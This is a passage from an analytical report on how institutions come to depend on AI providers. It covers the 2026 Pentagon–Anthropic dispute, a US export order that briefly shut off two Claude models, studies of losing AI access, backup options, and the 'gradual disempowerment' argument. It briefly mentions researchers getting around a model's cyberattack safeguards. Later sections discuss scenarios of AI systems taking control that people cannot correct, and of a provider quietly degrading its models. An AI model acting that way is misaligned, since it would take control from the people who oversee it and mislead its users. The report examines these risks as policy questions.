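It could also frighten suppliers away. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the same warning in Anthropic's petition. So far, there is little sign of a shortage, because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to take over the work.

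The government also still wants Anthropic's products. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so at least one part of the military apparently still found something useful in Anthropic's models that it could not easily get elsewhere.

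### Why most buyers cannot copy the Pentagon

A hospital that has a dispute with its AI provider can sue for breach of contract or buy from someone else. It can't label the provider a security risk, order it to keep working for six months or tell the provider's other customers to leave. It usually can't keep a copy of the model either, because most customers send their requests to computers that the provider or a cloud company controls.

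The Pentagon could also shorten its own search for a replacement, because it has a say in how quickly a rival gets security approval and its contracts bring a provider prestige as well as revenue. A hospital has to wait for regulators and software suppliers it doesn't control, and few providers would rearrange their plans to win its contract.

Other governments have only some of these powers. A country can ban a provider from its market, but if that market supplies 1% of the provider's revenue, the threat matters about as much as one from a single large company. The country also can't easily force a foreign provider to keep supplying it. The provider's home government may have more influence. In June, for example, foreign customers lost access to two Anthropic models when US export controls led the company to withdraw them. A group of countries such as the European Union could make a more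 serious threat because it controls access to a much larger market.

Buyers without such powers can still limit the disruption of losing a provider. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons and aircraft for the Pentagon, also agreed to stop using Claude after Trump's order. It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single AI provider for any part of its work.

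## The shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026

The Pentagon chose to stop using Claude and took about seven months to do it. In June 2026, customers around the world lost access to two newer Claude models in one evening, although they wanted to keep using them and Anthropic wanted to keep selling them. The US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic could comply only by shutting them off for everyone.

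### Three days of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding. The order took effect immediately, so customers had almost no warning, compared with almost five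 days for Windsurf and 76 for Cursor. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best model until that week.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could find the same weaknesses.

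On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

Fable came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

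### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department acted through an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two powers. One comes from a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

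The law firm Mayer Brown considers the order new in two ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its parameters or code, as a controlled technology. Commerce also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce this power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that Commerce often sends such letters about sales of chips to China, but had never sent one this broad.

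A careful customer could therefore have checked the export rules in May and found no reason to expect a shutdown. Lifting the order did not settle whether it was lawful, so customers still cannot easily judge the risk of another order. Fortune (2026) described the remaining arrangement as essentially a licensing regime for the most advanced models.

### What customers lost

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigation lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion had good reason to use such strong words, because it wanted a court to block the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion had had access to Fable for only three days and was still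 building it into its products. Legion also argued that it could never make up the lost ground, but its competitors had lost Fable on the same evening, so only those relying on other companies' models could have pulled ahead.

Customers outside the United States made similar complaints. EGDF, a federation of European games developers, said studios had to adapt overnight after losing models they used for prototyping, translation and testing. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Few hospitals could have started to depend on a model within three days of its launch, so most of these users were probably still trying it out.

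Some customers moved to competitors. In Every's *Fable, Disabled* (2026), a writer says he had split his work about evenly between Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and switched almost entirely to Codex after the shutdown. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, looked for the same effect on OpenRouter, where Anthropic's share of the tokens sent to models fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% two weeks later. Over the same period, the share of GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rose to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

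Its daily figures suggest a different explanation. In the three days after the shutdown, GLM handled fewer tokens than usual. Its traffic jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced a better version, which would have attracted users even without the shutdown. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was roughly a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out. Its share fell below the earlier level mainly because other developers' traffic grew faster.

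Nobody seems to have measured how much work customers lost, or how many had to stop work rather than go back to Opus 4.8. The research firm Forrester thought the direct damage was limited because companies had only had 72 hours to build anything around Fable.

A shutdown a year after launch could have done far more harm. By then, customers would have adjusted their instructions and tests to Fable, and some would no longer have kept a working setup for the older model. Changing models can also take time for legal reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company may first have to check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any industry regulations. The June shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how much customers depend on access to a model, though it is good evidence that access can end quickly.

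### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT provides a better measurement. The Italian authorities imposed it on 31 March over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study 88,022 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share and work together on code, in Italy, France and Portugal. They measured productivity by counting new projects, changes to code and proposals to add code to a project. Their data cover the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after.

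The study compares the change in Italy with the change in France and Portugal. For example, if activity fell by 4% in Italy and rose by 2% in the other two countries, Italian activity would be 0.96 / 1.02 = 94% of its expected level, a loss of about 6%. This assumes that activity in the three countries would have moved together without the ban. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant difference in trends before the ban and compared Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones who had similar records.

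The following table shows the estimated change in productivity relative to the weeks before the ban.

| Programmers | During the ban | After access returned |
|---|---|---|
| All | −6.4% | −0.7% |
| Novices (newest quarter on GitHub) | −15.2% | −8.5% |
| Intermediate (middle half) | −5.0% | −0.9% |
| Advanced (longest-standing quarter) | +0.4% | +7.1% |

Only the falls of 6.4% and 15.2% are clearly different from zero. The novices' 8.5% shortfall after the ban is borderline, and the data end too soon to show how long it lasted. Output didn't change significantly in either of the more experienced groups, though the intermediate group's result is also consistent with a loss of about 11%. Intermediate programmers started using 15.2% fewer new programming languages during the ban, so an organisation could learn less during an interruption without noticing any fall in output.

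The novices may have lacked the skill to keep up their pace alone, or they may have given up on projects they had been doing for fun. The study covers only public projects, to which many people contribute voluntarily. It defines novices by how long they had been on GitHub, so some may have been experienced programmers. Counting changes to code also does not measure the code's quality.

Bonabi and colleagues report that another study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, compared the four days before it with the four days after it began. That study found no significant overall effect on output, and less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short to see the full effect. But in their own results, productivity had already fallen by about 8% in the first week, so the length of the study cannot be the whole explanation.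 The 15.2% is therefore only one estimate of the ban's effect.

Programmers would probably lose much more today if all AI stopped working. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, they typically copied short pieces of code from it. They now give whole tasks to AI agents. But customers in June 2026 had many other general-purpose chatbots to turn to, while Bonabi and colleagues say that Italian programmers had none in 2023. The Italian ban is therefore useful evidence about dependence on AI in general, but weak evidence about what a customer would lose if one of several providers disappeared.

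### Four working days without AI

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people cope when they lose AI, which counting output cannot show. The researchers asked ten heavy users in South Korea to stop using chatbots for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer, an English teacher and a DJ. The participants wrote in an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use AI, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

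They often underestimated how long their work would take without AI. Some worked overtime, accepted lower standards or dropped tasks. One stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to her professor. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Several were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they thought it would be a burden, although some who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

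Participants also found that they understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt the results belonged to them. Four of them became clearer about which skills mattered in their profession. A short planned break could therefore help an organisation find out which tasks its staff should keep practising.

The study had only ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how large these effects are, and it did not measure anyone's output. It may also make losing AI look easier than it is. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Participants knew when the study would end, so they could put work off until then. Anthropic's customers did not know in June when the shutdown would end, and a hospital can't put off urgent cases for 18 days.

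### When a third party can end the relationship

So far, the danger to a customer has mostly come from the provider, which might raise its price, lower its quality or refuse to supply a competitor. In June, however, Anthropic lost sales and wanted to restore the service. Legion says in its lawsuit that Anthropic "took no independent action" against Legion and only obeyed the government.

A customer in this position depends on its provider, which depends on a government's permission. In Emerson's terms, the government has power over the customer without any relationship with it. The customer cannot protect itself by negotiating a lower price or a longer notice period, because the government is not a party to the contract. Contracts also commonly excuse a supplier that stops service because the law requires it.

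In the earlier example, the hospital gained $1 million a year from its AI service while it had good alternatives, and $3.5 million after losing them. If there is a one in ten chance that a government will stop the service for a year, the hospital's expected loss is $100,000 with good alternatives and $350,000 without them. The provider's expected loss of profit equals the hospital's loss in each case, because the two share the surplus equally. Both would gain from preventing the shutdown, but the government decides whether it happens.

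Anthropic and its customers can still have different interests in how a shutdown ends. Anthropic accepted the new filter to get Fable back, and programmers now have more requests blocked. Customers had no part in those talks. They also had no control over Anthropic's relations with the government, which were already poor because of the dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic for that reason. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

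Foreign customers were in a weaker position than American ones. The first organisations to get Mythos back were all American, and a foreign company has less influence over American officials. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously. Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers by then, and its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year.

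A customer's own government can also be the third party. In 2023, Italian users lost an American product because of a decision made in Italy. Buying from an Italian company would not have helped if that company had broken the same privacy rules.

### Backups and what they leave exposed

Since June, companies and governments have discussed several ways to protect themselves. Each removes some dependencies and leaves others.

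| Response | Protects against | Leaves dependence on |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | An order against one model | The provider and its government |
| Second American provider | Losing one provider | The US government; possibly the same cloud company and chips |
| Open-weight model on rented computers | The developer withdrawing the model | The cloud company and its government |
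| Open-weight model on the customer's own computers | The developer or a cloud company cutting off access | Replacement chips, new versions and skilled staff |
| Domestic provider | A foreign order against the model | The customer's own government; usually foreign chips and often a foreign cloud |

The cheapest of these, an older model, was enough for many customers in June because the order covered only Fable and Mythos. To rely on it again, a customer has to keep its instructions and tests for the older model working, and the next order has to be equally narrow.

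A second American provider would have helped too, since OpenAI's existing models stayed available. But the US government can restrict several providers at once. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Two models can also fail together for technical reasons. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models from different developers may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. A hospital that uses Claude and a competing model through the same cloud account would lose both if that account stopped working.

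Open-weight models offer stronger protection, because nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that runs on the customer's own computers. The Information reports that developers became more interested in them after building applications on Fable and then losing it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, was trying the Chinese models GLM and Kimi, though its chief executive said this was to keep costs down. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, companies including Microsoft were considering how to offer Chinese models on their platforms. This would be convenient for customers, but they would again depend on an American cloud company.

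A downloaded model keeps working but does not improve by itself, so its owner still relies on developers to publish better ones, and they can stop. Xu and colleagues note that Meta, which had made its Llama models widely available through 2025, did not publish the weights of its 2026 model Muse Spark. In July 2026, a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. This is true of contractual lock-in, but staff would still have to get used to a new model after a switch.

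Many European politicians responded to the shutdown by calling for domestic AI. Nolan reports that the European Union relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. France's Mistral is the EU's strongest developer, but its models are behind the American ones. A European hospital that switched to Mistral would no longer have to worry about an American order against its model, but it would still be exposed if Mistral ran that model on an American company's cloud or could not buy more American chips.

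On 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, the European Commission published a plan to reduce this dependence. It wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and encourage chip production, as part of an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. Nolan reports that the Commission had not yet confirmed who would pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, so suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory body, reports that American providers also offer Europe cloud services designed with local partners. Such a service might keep a hospital's records in France, but an order like the one in June would still cut off the model.

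Many companies may decide that the extra security is not worth the price. Birchall cites a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company with a commercial interest in the results. In it, 46% of British organisations said political instability was pushing them to keep AI work in the UK, but 43% said cost and performance mattered more than national control. Warner advises companies to reduce their most critical dependencies while alternatives improve, because complete independence would be too expensive.

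Cutting off access also gives customers a reason to protect themselves against future cutoffs. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the United States might gain leverage in the short term but encourage its allies to depend less on American AI. That risk gives the American government a reason for restraint, at least while allies can still develop alternatives.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe needs to match the largest American models. She suggests smaller ones that need less electricity and can run in smaller data centres. Smaller models are particularly suitable as backups, which only have to handle work that cannot wait. A hospital could use the best American model every day and keep a weaker one on its own computers for urgent letters, if its staff regularly practise switching to it.

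## The argument that institutions will stop needing people

When a hospital stops employing typists because AI now drafts its letters, it loses an alternative to its AI provider. The typists can also no longer put pressure on the hospital by threatening to leave, because it doesn't need them. If most organisations made the same change, people in general might lose much of their influence over companies and governments.

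*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument at length. In its scenario, companies, officials and voters each make sensible decisions to use AI, and together those decisions leave people with less and less influence. This can happen without a hostile AI or a sudden takeover.

### The argument step by step

In a simplified form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

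1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work.
2. AI can replace most of that work.
3. Competition rewards organisations that replace people with AI.
4. When people lose influence over one system, such as the economy, they also lose influence over others, such as the state.
5. People may therefore lose influence over all of these systems, with no way to get it back.

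People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may give people more influence than these actions do, and that we overlook this because every society so far has needed people. In their example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays for their work.

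States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An official can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks losing the army's loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but it might survive if AI systems could keep spreading it.

They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. The invented figures below show the difference, excluding any income from savings or the state.

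| | Starting point | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share paid for work | 60% | 20% | 3% |
| Total pay | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Price of necessities | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Necessities that pay can buy | 60 | 80 | 15 |

In the middle column, workers can buy a third more than before, so they would have little to complain about, even though companies now earn most of their money by serving someone else. In the last column, the economy is ten times its original size, but AI companies have outbid people for land and energy. As a result, necessities cost twice as much, and workers can buy only a quarter of what they used to.

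### How much work AI has replaced so far

The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to pay for work. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that it had stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. The latest official figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). In early 2000 it was 63.9% (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

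Another measure is the share of the American economy's total income that goes to workers' pay and benefits. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. But the article adds that a falling share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, since profits may be growing faster than pay.

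AI can't explain most of this fall. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the official share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least 7 of the 11 points lost since 2000 had probably gone before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In a November speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining by workers (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital also account for part of the fall.

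Barr also said that the decline had been particularly steep over the past year, which fits the idea that AI is starting to contribute to it. But AI could lower the labour share without replacing any workers. If companies spend heavily on chips and data centres, the firms that sell them make large profits, and the workers' share of income falls even if everyone keeps the same job at the same pay.

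More direct evidence is mixed. In the same speech, Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially young people with little experience. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, predicts that these workers will suffer first, as companies freeze entry-level hiring and then lay off people at higher and higher levels.

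Rising wages are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first and collapse shortly before that point. This can happen because early automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If AI drafts every contract in a minute, the lawyer who has to approve them becomes the bottleneck and can charge more. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks. We would therefore expect wages to rise in the early years of this scenario, just as we would if AI will always need human partners.

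The labour share is also an imperfect measure of workers' power. A few hundred people who keep a country's electricity running earn a tiny part of its income, but if they went on strike it would be a national emergency. Their power comes from the damage they could do by stopping work, which can stay the same while their pay falls behind profits. The fall in the labour share since 2000 therefore doesn't prove that American institutions need people less. They still need nurses, builders and soldiers, and AI would have to replace a great deal of physical work as well as office work before that changed.

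### Whether competition leaves a choice

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect competition to lead institutions to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas an expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow rules on safety and minimum pay when they hire a person, and few such rules apply to AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up, for instance if hospitals stop training specialists whose work AI might soon do.

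None of this forces a company to replace people when AI costs more or makes expensive mistakes. Governments can also protect a cautious company from its competitors. If regulators required every airline to have its pilots practise flying by hand, no airline would lose customers to a rival that saved money by skipping the practice.

Competition between countries is harder to control because no regulator has authority over them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens, the strongest economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. Whether this happens depends on how much a country sacrifices by keeping people in charge. Most countries could live with being 2% poorer than their rivals, but would find it much harder to accept an army half as effective. Nobody yet knows how large the sacrifice would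 be, because AI systems still work alongside people in most organisations.

### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a government that gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Such governments often give their citizens little political power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put every government in this position. They expect powerful organisations to stop investing in ordinary people once those people no longer produce the income.

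A simple tax system shows how the incentive could change. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60, and the government takes 30% of pay and 20% of all other income. It collects 18 from workers and 8 from other income, so workers supply 69% of its revenue. Now suppose AI doubles the country's income to 200 and the labour share falls to 10%. At the same tax rates, the government collects 6 from workers and 36 from other income. Its revenue is 62% higher, and workers supply only a seventh of it. If a recession put half of them out of work, the government would lose 3 of its 42 in revenue.

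The example of the oil states only partly supports this argument. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates spend generously on their citizens' schools and hospitals, the kind of investment Drago and Laine expect to disappear. But these citizens have little say in how they are governed. Their situation resembles relative disempowerment, and their benefits depend on rulers being able and willing to pay for them.

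The same two countries are a problem for the premise that institutions serve people because they need people's work. Foreigners do most of the work there, and the economy would stop without them, yet they can't vote and have weaker rights than citizens. Slave owners also needed the people they enslaved. Work gives people power only if they can refuse to do it, which is hard when the authorities can deport them for striking. So being needed isn't enough to secure rights, though it may still help people who are free to bargain.

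Norway is the usual counterexample. It was an established democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969. It taxes oil companies heavily, saves much of the money in a public fund and follows a guideline on how much to spend each year. Norwegians kept their political rights when their government acquired a huge new source of income. Many countries that now use AI are also established democracies, and they could tax AI profits in a similar way.

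However, oil can't do Norwegians' jobs, so their government still needs teachers, police officers and soldiers, and it still collects a lot of tax from workers. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but much weaker evidence about whether a democracy would last if its government could run the country without its citizens' help.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

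Economists often object, citing *comparative advantage*, that people will have useful work even if AI is better at everything. Computing time used for one task can't be used for another, so it makes sense to use AI where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people.

Suppose that in one hour of computing, AI can either check 1,000 invoices or do research worth $500. A person can check 20 invoices an hour. Using AI for the invoices means giving up the research, so each invoice it checks costs the company 50 cents in lost research. The company should therefore be willing to pay a person up to 50 cents per invoice, or $10 an hour, even though AI is 50 times faster.

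Now suppose companies build so many data centres that the next hour of computing would add only $50 worth of research. Checking an invoice with AI costs 5 cents, so the most a company would pay a person to do it is $1 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in checking invoices, and both sides would gain from hiring her at that wage or less. But nobody in a rich country can live on a dollar an hour. If supervising and insuring her costs another $2 an hour, the company won't hire her at any wage.

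If researchers instead keep finding better uses for AI and an hour of computing becomes worth $5,000, the same person could earn up to $100 an hour. Wages in this kind of work therefore depend on whether computing becomes abundant faster than people find valuable ways to use it. They also depend on the price of food, housing and electricity, which could rise if data centres compete for the same land and energy.

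Some people, such as priests, nannies and footballers, will keep their jobs because customers want a human to do them. How many can make a living this way depends on how much money those customers have. If most income goes to a few owners of AI companies, those owners would have to spend a large share of it on human services to support many such jobs.

Even a job that pays enough to live on may carry little power. In Emerson's terms, a worker's power over an employer depends on what the employer would lose if she left. If AI could do her work for a dollar an hour more than she costs, her leaving would cost the employer a dollar an hour, so she could demand little more than that. Comparative advantage could therefore keep everyone employed without protecting their influence.

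### Owning shares and voting

People who don't work can still receive income from capital, such as shares in AI companies, but most people now own too little for this to replace their wages. EconoTimes reports that the wealthiest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, and the bottom half hold about 2%. If all income came from wealth and nobody redistributed it, the bottom half would receive only about 2% of the total. Even the households between the middle and the top tenth hold only 17% of publicly traded shares by value.

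Governments could spread ownership more widely, for instance by setting up a public fund like Norway's and paying everyone a dividend from it. This would do more to prevent poverty than to stop people losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Capital protects its owners best when the growing part of the economy needs it, and owners who don't understand that part may choose the wrong investments.

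A dividend also makes people dependent on whoever pays it. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to worry about losing their cooperation, but this dependence is reversed when citizens live on government payments and fear losing the government's favour. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think redistribution could move the problem from the economy to the state without solving it.

The best reply to this worry is that people can vote. Most pensioners, for example, have stopped working and depend on the state for much of their income, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Pensioners have this power because they vote in large numbers, and each of their votes counts as much as a worker's.

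Governments may respect elections partly because they depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. If a president lost an election and wouldn't leave office, civil servants could stop following orders, workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fire on crowds. This also protects pensioners, who no longer have jobs they could refuse to do. If AI systems ran the ministries, the factories and much of the army, few people would be in a position to refuse. Elections might survive anyway, since many politicians sincerely believe in them and courts would still defend them. But they would then depend on the beliefs of the people in power, and the public would have much less ability to resist if those beliefs changed.

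### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse and almost none that slows it down. They cite the tobacco industry's use of money to influence politicians and public attitudes as an example of how power in one system spreads to others. Jedlička thinks they should give as much attention to the people who organise against such industries.

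Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects the people whom AI displaces to be harder to ignore than the Luddites, because many are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise.

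He also thinks society could change course before AI becomes powerful enough to replace most people, because people expect to be replaced. He calls such a turning point a *social singularity*. If people believe they will lose control and act in time, that prediction could prove false. Countries may also take different paths. For example, the European Union's stronger protection for workers might soften the shock of job losses.

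Recent events give him some support. According to Reuters, the American midterm elections in November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI buildout. The public is less passive than the gradual scenario might suggest. But voters who object to a data centre near their home don't necessarily want their bank to employ more people, and a government can delay construction without changing how companies use AI.

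Jedlička's criticism is stronger against the claim that people will slide into disempowerment without noticing than against the claim that they will end up disempowered. He acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had little lasting effect. He also accepts that governments may ignore warnings, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out.

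People have the most power to resist while institutions still need them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. The screenwriters could put pressure on studios because the studios still needed scripts. If the writers had waited until AI could write every script the studios wanted, a strike would not have hurt the studios. Protesters face a similar problem if the police can use AI to predict unrest and break it up early, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

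### Who would gain the power that people lose

If institutions stopped needing people, power over their decisions would pass to someone or something else, whether governments, AI systems themselves or the owners of AI companies. A remedy that works against one of these may not help against the others.

Jean-Paul Carvalho, a political economist at Oxford, worries mainly about the owners of AI. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* describes his view that public schools, welfare states and votes for everyone came from a bargain between elites and the workers they needed. If a few AI providers replaced those workers, they would have power over companies, public agencies and tax revenue. A provider could also make the models it supplied to one country 1% worse each year. The models would be almost 10% worse after a decade, and the country might never work out why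 its economy was falling behind.

Competition makes this outcome less likely. Barr said it had so far kept access to AI relatively broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026). The essay *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* proposes making AI available to everyone so that a few owners cannot control it. Institutions would then depend less on AI providers, but they still wouldn't need the people AI had replaced. Broad access would help a hospital that fears its provider, but not the hospital's former typists, because a cheap open-weight model replaces them just as well as an expensive one from a monopolist.

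The power that people lose could go to governments at least as plausibly as to AI companies. The American government has already excluded Anthropic from military systems and forced it to withdraw two models, which Anthropic's owners could not prevent. A government that used AI to run its offices, police and army, and taxed AI companies to pay for it, would need much less cooperation from the public. Giving the state more control over AI companies, the obvious remedy for their power, would make this danger worse. Independent courts, elections and limits on surveillance would be more useful.

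AI systems could also end up with the power themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may hand over decisions to AI because it decides faster than anyone can check. This could happen without the systems rebelling or owning anything. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by people, that could hold property, sign contracts and answer for its actions in court. They want to make it easier to hold somebody responsible when AI causes harm, and every such company would need identifiable human owners.

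Their proposal also illustrates how ownership and control can separate. Suppose a retired teacher owns one of these companies. She receives the profits, while its AI managers decide what to buy, whom to hire and which other AI systems to trust. She can sell it, but if every company she could buy instead works the same way, selling gives her no more influence over what the economy produces, so she would be rich but still disempowered in the relative sense.

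This version is the most speculative of the three because it requires AI systems that pursue their own goals over long periods and people who can't or won't correct them. An economy run by AI systems might eventually serve nobody's interests, unlike one run by human owners or a government, which is why Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a possible result.

### From a dependent hospital to a powerless public

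Institutions can depend heavily on AI providers and still need people. A hospital that can't work without Claude may be equally unable to work without nurses. The nurses can still strike, so the hospital has to listen to them as well as to Anthropic.

The connection is the staff whom AI replaces. When the hospital lets its typists go, it loses bargaining power with the provider, and the typists lose theirs with the hospital. But this affects only that hospital and its typists. If the typists find jobs as carers or receptionists, other institutions need them, and people as a whole have lost little.

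Dependent institutions would therefore lead to a disempowered public only if AI replaced people faster than institutions found other uses for them, until most people had no work that anyone would miss. Nobody has established that this will happen. Earlier machines also replaced a great deal of work, and the people who lost it, or their children, eventually found something else to do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks, whereas AI may also learn whatever new work people move into. This is a good reason not to rely on history, but it is a prediction about future AI that the labour market does not yet confirm.

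Even if it did, people would still have to lose the ability to reverse the change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on separate evidence for each of three stages, in which people first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose real influence, and finally lose any realistic way of restoring it. They point out that delegation alone does not prove the later stages, since people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

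Firm-level dependency matters most at that last stage. Suppose voters decide in 2040 that hospitals, courts and tax offices should rely less on AI. The change will be expensive but possible if those institutions still have people who know the work. But if they stopped training people ten years earlier, a new law can't bring the skills back, and voters may have to choose between keeping the AI and going without the service. A series of reasonable purchasing decisions could therefore make a loss of influence much harder to undo, even though those decisions would not have caused the loss by themselves.

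## How to measure a loss of bargaining power

An institution can lose bargaining power years before its AI provider raises prices. If it waits for a price rise to assess its alternatives, it may find that the staff who used to do the work have left and no one has been trained to replace them. It therefore has to measure its alternatives while the service is still cheap and working well.

The table lists seven indicators. Six apply to a single institution, and the last applies to a whole economy.

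| Indicator | What to calculate | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | Money, lost output and days needed to move real work to another supplier | A trial on one task |
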